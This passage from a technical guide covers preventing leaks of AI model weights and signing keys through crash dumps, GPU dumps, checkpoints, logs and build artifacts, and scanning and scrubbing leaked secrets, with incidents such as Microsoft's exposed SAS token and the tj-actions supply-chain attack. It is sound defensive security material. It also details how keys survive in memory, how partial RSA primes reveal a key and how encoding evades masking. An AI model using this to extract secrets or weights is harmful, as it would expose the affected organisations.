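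Training changes the weights at every step, so dumps from different days contain parts of different versions of the model. Late in training, these versions may be similar enough for a mixture to roughly work. The weights on a serving machine stay the same until the company releases a new version, so until then dumps from different weeks and machines fit together exactly, as long as the machines divide the model in the same way. If each dump came from one of the eight positions at random, a folder would have a full set after about 22 dumps on average (8 × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/8)). A company with hundreds of serving machines could accumulate that many without anyone noticing that the folder now held the whole model.

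### Checkpoints and the copies around them

Engineers know about the main checkpoint directory because they use it to restart the job. A register of approved weight copies can cover it. Staging copies, which the software makes on the way to permanent storage, are easier to miss.

ByteDance's system keeps these copies both in CPU memory and on local solid-state drives. A checkpoint staged in shared memory can outlast the process that made it and remain there until someone deletes it or the machine restarts. Copies on a drive last longer, and the drive may leave the job. When ByteDance can't tell which machine is faulty, it removes the whole group where the fault could have started, then tests those machines separately. In a job on 9,600 GPUs, that might mean removing eight machines when only one or two are faulty. Any of their drives could still hold checkpoint data, so the inventory should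 cover machines waiting for tests, repair or disposal.

Debugging also produces checkpoints. Meta had 37 interruptions from numerical errors, including calculations that a processor got wrong without reporting a fault. Engineers had to inspect the weights to trace one of these errors to 32 neighbouring parameters, out of 2 trillion, whose values had suddenly become enormous. Meta also finds machines that make mistakes by having servers repeat identical training steps and comparing the resulting checkpoints. The deletion schedule for the main training run may not cover these files.

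### Logs, traces and notebooks

Most everyday debugging files are too small to hold much of a model, but secrets can easily go unnoticed in them. A plain stack trace lists functions and line numbers, but some tools add the values of each function's variables, which could include a key passed from one function to another. A script that prints every environment variable at startup, a common way to check a job's settings, writes any access tokens among them to the log.

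Profiler traces record how long each operation took and often the dimensions of the arrays it worked on. They don't contain the weights, but the dimensions reveal a good deal about the model's architecture, which a thief also needs.

"Memory snapshot" is an ambiguous inventory entry. PyTorch uses the term for a list of the blocks in GPU memory, with the size and origin of each but not the contents. A virtual machine snapshot can include everything in the machine's memory, and a Java heap dump includes the strings the program was using, so either may contain a signing key.

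Engineers can find many faults without saving any memory contents. Meta's diagnostic tool records how GPUs communicate and typically needs less than 1 MB per GPU. Salpekar and colleagues tested it by causing about 1,500 faults that made jobs hang, and it correctly identified the faulty server in 97.8% of cases. This result is relevant when someone claims to need full dumps routinely.

Researchers often work in notebooks, documents that combine code with its results. If someone prints a password to check it, the notebook saves it with the code, and colleagues who receive the file get the password too. Copies can also remain in experiment trackers, which are shared databases of training runs. ByteDance uses one called wandb to follow measurements such as the training error. Trackers usually accept files too, so a researcher can upload a whole checkpoint next to the graphs, sometimes to another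 company's servers.

### Build and release machines

Copies of a model's signing key are most likely to remain on the machines that package and sign the model. Build software usually assembles a container image in layers, one for each step. If one step copies in a key and a later step deletes it, the key remains in the earlier layer, where anyone who can download the image can extract it. Build logs may also show the key if a command prints its settings, and most developers can usually read those logs.

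Swap space is disk space where the operating system puts memory contents when memory runs short. A key can end up there while the signing program is running and remain until something overwrites it. Operators of large clusters often turn swap off, but it is often on for release machines and researchers' workstations, so whoever compiles the inventory should check those machines separately.

An engineer who can't explain a GPU fault may send the dump to the manufacturer. The manufacturer then decides who reads that copy and when to delete it, subject to the contract.

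The table is a starting inventory. Except for systemd's defaults, its access and lifetime entries describe common arrangements, and a company should replace them with what it finds on its own systems.

| Place | What it can hold | What creates it | Who can usually read it | How long it usually lasts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Application logs and stack traces | Secrets in settings, errors and variables | Normal running and failures | Most engineers | Weeks to years |
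| Lists of environment variables | Passwords, access tokens, keys | Startup scripts, error handlers | Anyone who can read the log or report | As long as the log or report |
| CPU core dumps | Keys in use; weights and optimizer data in CPU memory | Some crashes; an engineer's request | Administrators, then users of the debugging environment | A few days under systemd; longer once copied |
| GPU core dumps | Everything in GPU memory | GPU faults or an engineer's request, if turned on | Anyone with access to the job's folder | Until someone deletes them |
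| Profiler traces | Details of the architecture | An engineer studying speed | The project team | Until someone deletes them |
| Heap dumps and virtual machine snapshots | Keys and anything else in memory | Administrators, automatic tools | Administrators, application teams | Days to months |
| Checkpoints | The whole model, usually with optimizer data | The training job; debugging tests | The research team | Months or longer |
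| Staging caches | Parts of checkpoints | Checkpoint software | Administrators, the job's own account | Until overwritten, deleted or, in memory, lost at restart |
| Swap space | Anything from CPU memory | A shortage of memory | Administrators; anyone who obtains the disk | Until overwritten |
| Container images | Keys and files from any build step | Each build | Anyone who can download the image | As long as the company keeps the image |
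| Build logs | Secrets that commands print | Each build | Most developers | Weeks to years |
| Notebooks and experiment trackers | Printed secrets, uploaded checkpoints | Researchers | The project team, sometimes an outside host | Often indefinitely |
| Reports to vendors | Any attached log or dump | A request for support | The vendor's staff | Depends on the vendor |
| Backups | Copies of all of the above | A schedule | Backup administrators | Months to years |

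### The 38 TB that Microsoft's researchers exposed

In June 2023, Microsoft learned of a leak from its AI research division. Researchers there had posted a GitHub link for downloading some image-recognition models. Wiz's *38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers* reports that the link gave access to the entire storage account, including 38 TB of private data. The account held backups of two employees' workstations, with passwords, private keys and more than 30,000 internal messages from 359 employees.

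The link contained a SAS token, a type of access token used in Microsoft's Azure cloud. Anyone with the link could read, overwrite or delete the files. Wiz pointed out that an attacker could have hidden malicious code in the published models, because their file format allowed code to run when someone loaded them. Fortune (2023) quoted Microsoft's statement that the leak exposed no customer data and put no other internal services at risk.

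The researchers first published the token in July 2020, with an expiry date of 5 October 2021. The day after it expired, someone replaced it with one valid until 2051. Microsoft cancelled the replacement on 24 June 2023, two days after Wiz reported it, so the exposure lasted almost three years.

An inventory based on what the storage was for would have listed models and training data but missed the workstation backups, which contained the passwords and keys. Checking the account's settings would not have helped much either, because the account appeared to be private. Users create this type of token on their own computers, and Azure keeps no record of it. An inventory has to include links and tokens that give access to storage, and in this case someone would have had to search the team's public code to find one.

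Nor would the amount of data necessarily have looked suspicious. In the running example, three resumable checkpoints would take up 42 TB.

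## Keeping secrets and weights out of logs and dumps

A company has to restrict, search and eventually delete every copy in its inventory. It can avoid much of that work by stopping software from writing secrets and weights into diagnostic data. Secrets often end up in files meant for debugging. *Crashing Privacy*, a study of six years of leaked crash reports from a web browser, found more than 20,000 session and token identifiers and 600 passwords. Those are totals, not rates, and a browser handles more passwords than a training job does.

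### Turning CPU dumps off

Disabling crash dumps keeps keys out of them. On Linux, setting the maximum dump size to zero isn't always enough. Systemd needs two settings, because Storage=none alone still lets each dump reach the disk briefly. According to Debian's copy of the manual, adding ProcessSizeMax=0 turns off all dump handling except a log entry.

A program can also mark itself as non-dumpable at startup by calling prctl, a Linux function that changes a process's own settings. Linux then writes no dump if the program crashes, and ordinary users can't attach a debugger to it. Changing the machine's dump settings later for another purpose won't undo this protection.

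These settings only cover crashes. An administrator can still copy the memory of a running program with a tool such as gcore, which *core(5)* mentions. A dump of the whole machine, or a snapshot of a virtual machine, can include every program's memory regardless of the programs' settings. Turning dumps off also makes crashes harder to diagnose, because the log entry for a crash then contains little more than the program's name and the signal that ended it.

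On Windows, the error-reporting service keeps no local dumps unless an administrator turns them on in the registry. The administrator can choose between small dumps, which consist mostly of stacks, and full ones. A stack is the memory where running functions keep their local variables, so even a small dump can contain a key. A program can exclude a block of its memory from these reports by calling WerRegisterExcludedMemoryBlock, but other tools that write dumps may still include that block.

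### Choosing what a dump contains

Linux sorts a process's memory into categories, and the coredump_filter setting controls whether each one is included in a core dump. The default includes private and shared working memory. A process inherits the setting from the program that started it, so an administrator can change it in the script that launches a job.

The filter's categories are too broad to keep a key out of a dump without also losing the stack trace, which is usually what the engineer wants. Private working memory is a single category that covers both the stacks and the heap, where programs keep most of their long-lived data. The filter is more useful for weights, because some checkpoint software stages its copies in shared memory, which the administrator can leave out while keeping the stacks.

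To exclude a specific range of memory from a core dump, the programmer has to mark it with MADV_DONTDUMP, which overrides coredump_filter (Kerrisk, 2012). According to the Linux kernel's *coredump*, the note that accompanied the change, the author mainly wanted it for QEMU, a program that runs virtual machines and would otherwise dump all of a virtual machine's memory along with its own. The note also suggests it for security-sensitive programs.

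Even specialists can overlook MADV_DONTDUMP, which excludes a chosen region of memory from core dumps. In a mailing-list exchange, *mmap flags* (2018), the security researcher Solar Designer asked for a way to do this, arguing that a library shouldn't have to change a setting for the whole process because of one sensitive region. Someone replied that MADV_DONTDUMP already did it.

The mark applies to one location and doesn't follow copies of the data. Software that writes its own dumps also has to check for the mark. For example, QEMU's mode for running single programs needed a patch before its dumps excluded marked locations.

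Linux 5.14 added memfd_secret, a stronger option for small secrets. Linux leaves this memory out of dumps, never moves it to swap space, and removes it from the kernel's own map of memory, which makes the secrets harder to steal through a kernel flaw. The code, by Rapoport (2021), also clears the memory when the program releases it. According to Linux man-pages' *memfd_secret(2)*, the feature has been on by default since Linux 6.5, but its protection isn't absolute.

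This kind of memory is typically limited to a few megabytes, which is plenty for a key but too little for model weights. Raising the limit wouldn't help much. Rapoport explains in *mm* that Linux also blocks the kernel functions that give direct access to the pages. GPU drivers normally rely on such functions to move data between CPU memory and the GPU, so the program would have to copy the weights into an ordinary buffer first. Nor does this memory stop the program that owns a key from copying it to an ordinary buffer or writing it to a log.

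### Why overwriting a secret can fail

Overwriting a secret after use shortens the time in which a crash could expose it. This doesn't help if the program crashes while using the secret, and the overwrite may fail even without a crash.

An optimising compiler may delete the code that overwrites a secret with zeros, because nothing reads the zeros afterwards. Chow and colleagues described this flaw in cryptographic software. Programmers can now use functions designed to survive optimisation, such as explicit_bzero on Linux and SecureZeroMemory on Windows, but they have to call these functions on every path out of the code that handles the secret, including error paths.

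Even a reliable overwrite clears only the buffer it targets. The cryptographic library may have its own decoded copy of the key. If a buffer grew, the program may have moved it to a new address and left the old contents behind. Compiled code may have loaded part of the key into a processor register and then saved the register to the stack. An application programmer can't reliably find these copies, so the library has to clear its own copies.

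Alexander (2018) proposed that Linux wipe marked memory whenever a program releases it or exits, even after a crash. Linux does this for memory allocated with memfd_secret. Wiping protects the data from the next program to use that memory, but it wouldn't keep an ordinary buffer out of a crash dump, because Linux writes the dump before it releases the memory.

### Scrash: moving sensitive data into one region

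All of these methods require somebody to know where the secrets are. Broadwell, Harren and Sastry (2003), in *Scrash*, built a system that works this out by analysing the program. It takes the source code of a program written in C and does the following:

1. The programmer marks the variables that hold sensitive data, or marks functions whose results are always sensitive, such as the one that reads from the keyboard.
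2. An analysis tool follows every assignment. If a marked variable could pass its value to another variable, the tool marks that one too.
3. Scrash rewrites the program so that all marked variables are in a separate region of memory. Local variables go on a second stack.
4. After a crash, a small cleaning program finds the region in the dump and overwrites it.

The researchers tested this on ssh, a program for logging in to remote computers, by making it crash after entering the password "abracadabra". The dump from the original program had the password on the stack. In the dump from the rewritten program, the password was in the sensitive region, and the cleaner removed every occurrence.

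The design that keeps sensitive local variables on a second stack raised the time to copy a 100 MB file with scp, which uses ssh, from 20.5 to 21.7 seconds, or 6%. An earlier design, which put those variables on the heap, added 33%. In a deliberate worst-case test, with hundreds of millions of very short function calls, the overheads were 22% for the second stack and 373% for the heap.

Scrash also required manual changes to ssh. The researchers changed 33 lines to satisfy the analysis tool and replaced the function ssh used to request all its heap memory, because the tool would otherwise have treated everything on the heap as sensitive. Even then, it marked 59% of the stack variables and 98% of the heap requests as sensitive. The unmarked heap requests included those for the data structures that track the state of the connection, which the researchers thought more useful for debugging than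 the user's data.

Some information still leaks. If a program branches on whether a password starts with a lower-case letter, the stack trace may reveal whether it does. That hardly matters for a signing key. Copies inside libraries matter more, because Scrash can't rewrite a library without its source code, and a library that copied one of an RSA key's primes to the ordinary stack would reveal the whole key. The cleaner also runs after the system has written the dump, so a complete copy exists on disk for a while. Broadwell and colleagues suggested building the cleaner into the operating system to avoid this.

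### Leaving weights out of GPU dumps

A full GPU dump can be very large. *CUDA coredump file corrupted*, a question on NVIDIA's developer forum, includes a log of a program writing 16.8 GB of GPU memory to its working directory. In the trillion-parameter example, the training data structures on one GPU take up almost as much memory.

An engineer can leave most of this out. *CUDA-GDB*, NVIDIA's manual for its GPU debugger, lists the first four options below. You found that the fifth also works, although NVIDIA hadn't documented it.

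| Option | What it leaves out | What that can contain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| skip_global_memory | The GPU's main memory | Weights, gradients, optimizer data, training data, users' prompts |
| skip_shared_memory | Fast working memory that groups of threads share | Small blocks of weights and data in use |
| skip_local_memory | Extra memory for individual threads | Intermediate results |
| skip_nonrelocated_elf_images | Duplicate copies of the GPU program | Program code |
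| skip_constbank_memory | Memory for constants | Settings and the arguments of GPU functions |

The first option matters most because the weights are in global memory. With all five options, the dump still includes the GPU's registers, the small storage cells that hold the numbers used in each calculation. NVIDIA's H100 has about 33 MB of registers. Even if they all held weights, which would never happen, the dump would contain about 1/60,000 of the example model.

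Upgrading CUDA or using a different debugging tool can undo this protection. In CUDA 13.0, NVIDIA removed CUDA_ENABLE_LIGHTWEIGHT_COREDUMP, a single setting for small dumps, so a company whose scripts rely on it could start producing full dumps after an upgrade. NVIDIA's Compute Sanitizer, which checks programs for memory errors, can also write GPU dumps, and a user complained in *running compute-sanitizer with memcheck tool with command line* that it didn't support the skip options.

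A GPU fault normally triggers a CPU dump as well, which needs to be prevented separately. NVIDIA documents an option for this called skip_abort, which lets the CPU program continue after the GPU dump is complete. You found that a bug in this feature could cause the program to ignore the fault and continue with corrupted data, which a training job could then save in its next checkpoint. It is safer to turn off the CPU dump through Linux and let the program stop.

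An engineer can also send a GPU dump straight to another program instead of a file, so the company could encrypt it before it reaches the disk. A GPU in confidential-computing mode produces dumps only if someone has also enabled a mode for development tools. A company can check whether that mode is on before a machine joins production.

### What a stripped GPU dump can still show

A stripped dump still records which GPU function failed, the type of error and the thread that caused it. If the engineers compiled the program with line numbers, they can use the dump to find the exact line of code. zdevito (2022) found a surprising amount of information in GPU dumps even from programs compiled without any debugging data.

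The dump is often much more useful than the ordinary error message. A CPU continues running after it sends work to the GPU, so the program may not report a fault until it reaches an unrelated operation. In one of You's tests, a program ran two GPU functions in sequence, the first of which tried to write far outside its array. The error appeared only when the program copied the results back. Making CUDA wait for each function to finish didn't identify the faulty one, but the dump did. In another test, the faulty function was part of a CUDA graph, a recorded sequence that the GPU runs as a unit. The dump again identified the function and showed an implausibly large number of thread groups, which pointed to the mistake.

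vLLM's developers had a real case of this with a model called GLM-4.5V. The error message pointed to code that combines results from several GPUs. A CUDA core dump led them instead to a function that encodes the positions of words, whose author had assumed that two of the model's dimensions were always equal. In GLM-4.5V they weren't. vLLM's guide to hanging programs uses the same options to investigate GPU functions that never finish.

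The GPU writes no dump for some faults, including many hardware errors and failed requests for GPU memory, so including the memory would make no difference in those cases. When there is a dump, stripping the memory from it prevents the engineer from looking at the data. If a function reads a damaged table and uses a value from it as an address, the stripped dump shows where the program used the bad address, but may not show how the table was damaged.

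### Removing bad fields or approving good ones

Most logging systems can remove fields that somebody has listed as sensitive. Suppose a training program logs its settings at startup, including a token for the checkpoint storage. A filter that removes any field with "token" or "password" in its name will remove "storage_token" but miss "storage_auth". It will also miss a web address containing a token, like the link in the Microsoft leak, and a library's error message that includes the whole failed request. If a programmer adds a secret that the filter doesn't match, the log will expose it until someone updates the filter.

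The alternative is to record only approved fields, such as the job number, the training step and an error code. If a programmer adds a field and forgets to get it approved, it will be missing from the log, and somebody who needs it will notice. A leaked password, however, can stay in a log for years without anyone noticing.

An approved field can still contain secrets if it accepts any text, as an "error message" field might, so it is better to approve fields that can contain only a number or one of a fixed set of codes. The company also has to handle output that bypasses its logging code. Python prints a stack trace when a program fails, and some libraries write directly to the terminal. If the log collector accepts these lines unchanged, they aren't checked against the approved list.

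Programmers can also store secrets in a type that hides its contents when printed, such as SecretStr in the Python library Pydantic. Printing a SecretStr shows only asterisks, and the programmer has to call a separate function to get the real value. This prevents the most common accidents, such as printing all the settings or including a function's variables in an error report. Reviewers can also search the code for every place that extracts the secret. But the type doesn't keep secrets out of crash dumps, because the secret is still in memory as ordinary text, and it doesn't stop a program from printing the secret after extracting it.

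### Apple's servers without general-purpose logs

Apple went much further with Private Cloud Compute, the servers it announced in June 2024 to run AI requests too demanding for its customers' devices. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* requires that a server not keep a user's data after answering, even for logging or debugging. Willison (2024) noted that this applies even to engineers trying to fix an outage.

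Gruber (2024) quotes Apple's description of how it enforces this. The servers have no remote shell, which administrators normally use to log in and type commands, and no interactive debugging. They don't include debugging software and can't load additional code to provide it. They also have no general-purpose logging system and produce only structured logs that Apple has specified and audited in advance, so the operating system in effect has a built-in list of approved logs.

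Apple lets outsiders check some of these claims by publishing the software image of every production version. Its *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* also announced a detailed security guide, a virtual version of the system for researchers and rewards for finding flaws. Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024), an early assessment by a security company, called the design a bold step forward but "not without flaws".

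The design makes faults harder to investigate. An engineer who needs a measurement nobody planned for has to add it to the software, get it approved and wait for a new release. The fault may not happen again after that. If the fault depends on a particular user's request, the engineer can't look at the request. Apple also had to build much of the system itself, which few companies could afford.

Apple wanted to protect users' data, but a server without debugging tools or free-form logs also gives weights fewer ways to leak. The approach suits machines that do one well-defined job, such as answering requests or signing releases. It would be hard to use for training, because researchers are always changing things there, as ByteDance's many planned restarts suggest.

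### Two crashes, with and without the controls

Return to the signing program that fails when the disk fills up. Without any controls, it leaves its key in both the log and the crash dump. (A key that stayed in an HSM would not be in the program's memory at all.)

With the controls in place, the program is marked as non-dumpable, keeps its main copy of the key in memfd_secret memory, and logs only approved fields. The failure leaves only a log entry with the program's name, the time and an error code for a full disk, which is enough to fix the problem. If the program had crashed inside the cryptographic library instead, the engineers would have no stack trace, but they could sign the same files again on a test machine with a worthless test key and dumps turned on.

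The company shouldn't rely on a partial dump of this program to keep the key out. Even if the dump omits the main copy of the key, a library may have put one of the key's primes elsewhere in memory.

In the second case, one of the 1,024 training processes tries to access GPU memory it shouldn't while staging a checkpoint in CPU memory. The staged data includes 14 GB of its own and 14 GB from another process. An engineer has already turned on GPU dumps to investigate this fault.

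| | Signing program | Training process |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What the files contain without controls | The key, in both the log and the dump | GPU dump: about 16 GB, including 2 GB of weights. CPU dump: up to 28 GB of checkpoint data and any tokens |
| CPU dump settings | Non-dumpable; Storage=none and ProcessSizeMax=0 | Off through Linux; if engineers need one, checkpoint buffers marked with MADV_DONTDUMP |
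| GPU dump settings | None needed | Off in normal use; all five skip options while investigating a fault |
| Log settings | Approved fields only | Approved fields only |
| What remains with controls | A log entry with an error code | The faulty function, thread and type of error; GPU registers; a log entry |

The training process should run with CPU dumps turned off, even if its checkpoint buffers are marked for exclusion from dumps. Linux stores a program's environment variables in the same memory area as its main stack, so a dump that includes the stack for debugging normally includes them too. If one of those variables holds the access token for the checkpoint storage, a thief could use those few dozen bytes to download the whole model. Turning CPU dumps off loses little, because they add little useful information after a GPU fault.

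If the checkpoint software crashed, however, the CPU dump might be the best evidence. The company could then turn CPU dumps on, provided it had marked the buffers and stopped passing tokens through environment variables.

### Can engineers still find the fault?

Many engineers object, with some reason, that a dump without its data is useless for the hardest bugs. Artzi, Kim and Ernst (2008) describe a crash in Eclipse, a program for writing software. Although the user sent a stack trace, the developers needed two days to reproduce the crash and then four minutes to fix it. A fault in a training job can be much harder to reproduce, because it may depend on timing and need a thousand GPUs. Running the job under a debugger would give more information, but zdevito considered this impractical for rare bugs.

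However, engineers can diagnose some failures without a full dump. Most of the cases in You's guide needed only the name of the faulty function, and Meta's diagnostic tool finds faulty servers without saving any weights. Researchers at Georgia Tech describe a system called Desensitization, which strips private data from crash reports but keeps the parts that show signs of an attack. Developers can add modules to it for other kinds of evidence.

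Many GPU faults also depend on the size and arrangement of the data rather than its values. The GLM-4.5V bug, for example, came from two unequal dimensions, so a model with the same dimensions and random weights should have failed in the same way. Engineers can safely take such a model to the debugging environment, or send it to NVIDIA, along with a full dump.

If the fault does depend on the real weights, engineers can examine them where they are. CUDA has a setting that stops the GPU when an error occurs, leaves its memory intact, and waits for someone to attach a debugger, so nobody has to save a dump. But the rest of the training job will probably have to wait too, and the engineer needs permission to debug in production, which is itself a risk.

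Numerical errors are the hardest case because the program may keep running and produce wrong results without a fault to trigger a dump. Random weights would not have helped Meta's engineers find the damaged parameters in their model. Engineers can debug with the real weights inside the production environment and take out only what they need to report, such as the positions of the damaged parameters and the size of the error.

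## Scanning and scrubbing files that already exist

Preventive settings don't clean up files a company saved before introducing them, and they will miss some new secrets. So the company also has to search its logs, dumps and debugging folders, and scrub or delete what it finds. Developers built most scanners, the programs that do this searching, for source code, which may contain passwords that programmers typed in. Most measurements of scanners' accuracy also come from code rather than diagnostic data.

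### How a scanner recognises a secret

Many secrets have a fixed format. The temporary tokens that GitHub, a code-hosting site, gives to its build machines start with "ghs_", and a private key stored as text normally starts with a line containing "BEGIN" and "PRIVATE KEY". A scanner can find these with a regular expression, which describes a pattern of characters. A narrow pattern raises few false alarms but finds only one kind of secret, while a broad one, such as any name ending in "key" or "token", also matches harmless text. *A Comparative Study of Software Secrets Reporting by Secret Detection Tools* (Basak, Cox and colleagues, 2023) found that scanners reported placeholders such as "testkey", and private-key header lines with no key underneath.

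Passwords often have no fixed format, so many scanners also measure randomness. The usual measure is Shannon entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p, where p is each distinct character's share of the string. A string of identical characters scores 0 bits, and one that uses 16 characters equally often scores 4. The formula ignores the order of the characters, so readable text can score as high as a token. "ThisIsAReallyLongString" scores about 4.1, almost the same as the 47-character jumble of letters and digits that Basak and colleagues compare it with. File hashes and the identifiers of code changes also look random, but they don't give access to anything.

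Some scanners test a suspected credential by trying it on the service that issued it. If the service accepts it, the alarm is real, but a rejected credential may have been genuine and since expired. This check needs a network connection, which a company may not want to allow from the machines that hold its crash dumps. It also doesn't work for signing keys, because they aren't used to log in to a service. Instead, the scanner can calculate the public key that belongs to a suspected private key and look for it in the company's list of public keys.

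A company also knows most of its own secrets, so it can store a hash of each one, then hash every stretch of the same length in a file and compare. This finds secrets with no recognisable format and almost never raises a false alarm, but it misses any secret the company hasn't registered, such as an engineer's personal token. A thief who stole the hashes couldn't recover a long random key from them, but could hash likely passwords until one matched. A keyed hash prevents this unless the thief also has the secret value needed to compute it.

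### Finding keys in raw memory

Text scanners miss many of the keys in a crash dump because the cryptographic library stores its decoded copies as binary numbers, sometimes with the bytes in reverse order.

*Playing 'Hide and Seek' with Stored Keys* (Shamir and van Someren, 1999) proposed finding keys by searching memory for stretches that look random, because program code and most ordinary data don't. Compressed data also looks random, so the search produces many false positives. Later methods rely on the mathematical structure of the keys.

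AES, the most widely used cipher for encrypting files and disks, expands a 16-byte key into a 176-byte table called a key schedule. The table has 11 blocks, and each block after the first is calculated from the one before it. Programs usually keep the whole table in memory to save time. To find keys, a search program recalculates the blocks in every 176-byte stretch of a dump and reports the stretch if they match. Random data practically never passes this check. The program can also allow for a few wrong bits, so it can find keys in slightly damaged memory. In 2008, searches of this kind recovered the keys of several disk-encryption products, including BitLocker and FileVault, from copies of computers' memory.

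RSA private keys have a standard binary format with recognisable bytes at the start. On a test machine running the Apache web server, a search for these bytes found several copies of the server's private key and no false positives. A search for the official identifier code for RSA found only false positives.

A company searching for its own RSA key can do better by testing whether any 128-byte number in the dump divides the public key's modulus (the product of the two primes). Only a prime from the private key will, so this works even when nothing around the prime marks it as part of a key. If the scanner tries every eighth byte, a 1 GB dump has 125 million starting positions, and testing each in both byte orders would take about four minutes at a microsecond per division. Many newer signing keys use elliptic curves, and those private keys are random numbers, often 32 bytes long. To find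 one this way, the scanner would have to calculate a public key for every position, which is much slower, so fingerprints are more practical.

A scrubber has to remove all of an RSA key, because a thief can calculate the rest from half of one prime, which is 64 consecutive bytes in a 2,048-bit key. If the key has a small public exponent, as most do, a random 27% of the private key's bits is also enough. A scrubber whose pattern matches only the "BEGIN" line leaves the key itself in the file.

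### How accurate scanners are

Researchers usually report a scanner's precision, the share of its alarms that point to real secrets, and its recall, the share of the real secrets that it finds.

| Test | Scanner | Precision | Recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Basak and colleagues, public code | GitHub's scanner | 75% | 36% |
| | Gitleaks | 46% | 88% |
| | TruffleHog | 6% | 52% |
| | SpectralOps | Under 1% | 67% |
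| Gorijala, web applications | SecretSifter | 86% | 78% |
| | TruffleHog | 90% | 37% |
| | SecretFinder | 4% | 32% |
| Rahman and colleagues, strings from public code | Fine-tuned language model | 99.7% | 97.5% |

Basak and colleagues ran nine scanners on 818 public code repositories containing 15,084 known secrets. SpectralOps raised more than 1.5 million alarms, of which 4,777 were real. No scanner did well at both finding secrets and avoiding false alarms, often for mundane reasons. One skipped web pages to avoid false alarms, although web pages were among the five file types with the most secrets. The recall figures in the table count a secret as found if the scanner reported it anywhere in the repository. Scrubbing every copy requires a stricter count, and by that count GitHub's scanner found only 3%.

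The scanners have changed since, but newer tests still show big gaps. Gorijala (2026), in *Secrets That Survive Everything*, tested nine scanners on 194 credentials in the code that one organisation's web applications sent to users' browsers. SecretSifter performed much better than the others, but Gorijala developed it. All nine scanners missed the same 27 credentials, which only a person reading the code found. Another 37 were blocks of encrypted settings sent with their decryption key, and only SecretSifter detected any of them.

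Gorijala also gave four of the scanners six extra patterns for the organisation's most common types of credential. On a subset of 129 credentials, this raised TruffleHog's recall from 7.0% to 49.6%. A scanner left on its default settings may therefore find few of a company's credentials.

Scanners for source code can also follow a value through the program. *AssetHarvester* (2024) describes a tool that traces passwords into the functions that connect to a database. On 2,114 database secrets, it had 92% precision and 90% recall, while nine ordinary scanners all had less than 50% precision and less than 41% recall. This method doesn't work on a log or a memory dump, which contains values but not the code that used them.

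Language models can instead use context to judge whether a string is a secret. Rahman, Wahab and colleagues (2025), in *Secret Breach Detection in Source Code with Large Language Models*, used regular expressions to find candidates, then gave a model each candidate and 200 characters of the surrounding code. Their best model, a version of the 8-billion-parameter LLaMA 3.1 fine-tuned for this task, wrongly flagged 4 of 1,500 harmless strings and missed 37 of 1,500 secrets. It took about 0.19 seconds per string on one consumer graphics card, so a company could run it without sending any data outside.

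That result probably overstates how well the method works. The dataset's 15,084 secrets have only 4,457 distinct values, and the researchers selected their samples at random, so some secrets in the test were probably also in the training data. The test also covered only strings that the regular expressions had already picked out, so the measured recall doesn't account for secrets that matched no pattern.

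Asking a model to read whole files is much slower. In *Can Open-Source LLM Agents Replace Static Application Security Testing Tools?* (2026), three models running on a local server took 30 to 90 seconds per file, or about 11 hours in total for 224 files. At a minute per file, one model would take almost two years to read a million files. The models also commonly flagged programs that load passwords from a separate settings file, even though this is a normal way to keep passwords out of code.

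Larger models may well do better. Claude Opus 4.7 found 166 of Gorijala's 194 credentials with 30 false alarms, but the test wasn't independent because the model had helped compile the list. Using another company's model means sending that company the diagnostic data, which creates one more copy.

### A million files with 100 secrets

A scanner's precision depends partly on how common secrets are in the files it scans. The 194 credentials in Gorijala's study came from 113 applications that each had at least one. In a debugging environment, nearly all files may be clean, so the same scanner's precision could be lower.

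Suppose that 100 of a million files contain a secret, and that a scanner has 90% recall and wrongly flags 0.1% of clean files. It will:

- find 90 of the 100 files with secrets;
- wrongly flag 0.1% of the other 999,900, or about 1,000 files;
- raise about 1,090 alarms in all, of which 90 ÷ 1,090, or about 8%, are real.

At five minutes per alarm, checking them would take one person about 91 hours, mostly spent on files with nothing wrong. High recall doesn't help if people stop using a scanner because so many of its alarms are false. Basak and colleagues warn of this problem, which is called alert fatigue.

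Rahman and colleagues' model wrongly flagged 4 of 1,500 harmless strings, or 0.27%. If it flagged clean files at the same rate, then in a million files, 100 of which contain secrets, it would raise about 2,700 false alarms, and fewer than 4% of its alarms would be real. The actual rate for files could be lower or higher, since many files contain no suspicious strings and others contain hundreds. But the model's 99.7% precision comes from a test where half the strings are secrets, so it is a poor guide to precision when only one file in 10,000 contains one.

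A second check helps a great deal if it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose the company follows each alarm with a live check or a comparison with its own keys, and this keeps 99% of the real alarms and 1% of the false ones. About 89 real alarms and 10 false ones remain, so 90% are real. However, the second check can't recover the 10 files that the scanner missed.

Showing that a false alarm rate is low also takes a large test. *Argus* (2025) presents a detector made of several language-model agents and tests how well it dismisses false secrets on 20 examples. Even a perfect score would be compatible with a false alarm rate of almost 14%. A company would need thousands of clean files, preferably its own, to confirm a rate near 0.1%. It can plant test secrets in the same files to measure recall.

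### How secrets get past masking

Many systems mask secrets while they write a log. GitHub does this for the builds it runs, masking secrets that the project has registered. GitHub says its software searches for each secret's exact value and common encodings of it, but doesn't guarantee that it will mask every secret because there are so many ways to transform a value. One common encoding is base64, which represents data as text by writing every three bytes as four ordinary characters.

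Here is what can happen to the password "blue42":

| What the program does | What the file contains | What a scanner has to do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Encodes it in base64 | Ymx1ZTQy | Search for the encoded form too, or decode the text |
| Encodes "ada:blue42", a username and password | YWRhOmJsdWU0Mg== | Allow for the secret starting anywhere in a group of three bytes |
| Encodes it in base64 twice | WW14MVpUUXk= | Decode repeatedly |
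| Prints it in two parts | "blue" and "42", with other text between | Guess which pieces belong together |
| Stores it as two-byte characters, as Windows often does | A zero byte after each letter | Search for this form too |
| Compresses the file | Bytes that depend on the surrounding text | Decompress the file first |
| Encrypts the file | Apparently random bytes | Obtain the decryption key |

Most of these happen without anyone trying to hide a secret. For example, many programs send a username and password to a website in the form shown in the second row, so a log of failed requests may contain them in that form. GitHub also advises against registering a whole block of structured settings as one secret, because a program is likely to print only part of the block, and that part won't match the registered secret.

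In March 2025, attackers used double encoding on purpose. Their target was tj-actions/changed-files, a free component that lists the files a programmer has changed. More than 23,000 code repositories used it in their automated builds, according to Unit 42's *GitHub Actions Supply Chain Attack* (2025), an investigation by researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks. The attack worked as follows:

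1. The attackers stole a token that allowed them to change the component.
2. On 14 March, they redirected all of its version labels to a malicious version. Projects that asked for an old, trusted version number now got the new code.
3. When a project ran a build, the malicious code read the memory of the build machine.
4. It searched this memory for values that GitHub's own software had labelled as secret.
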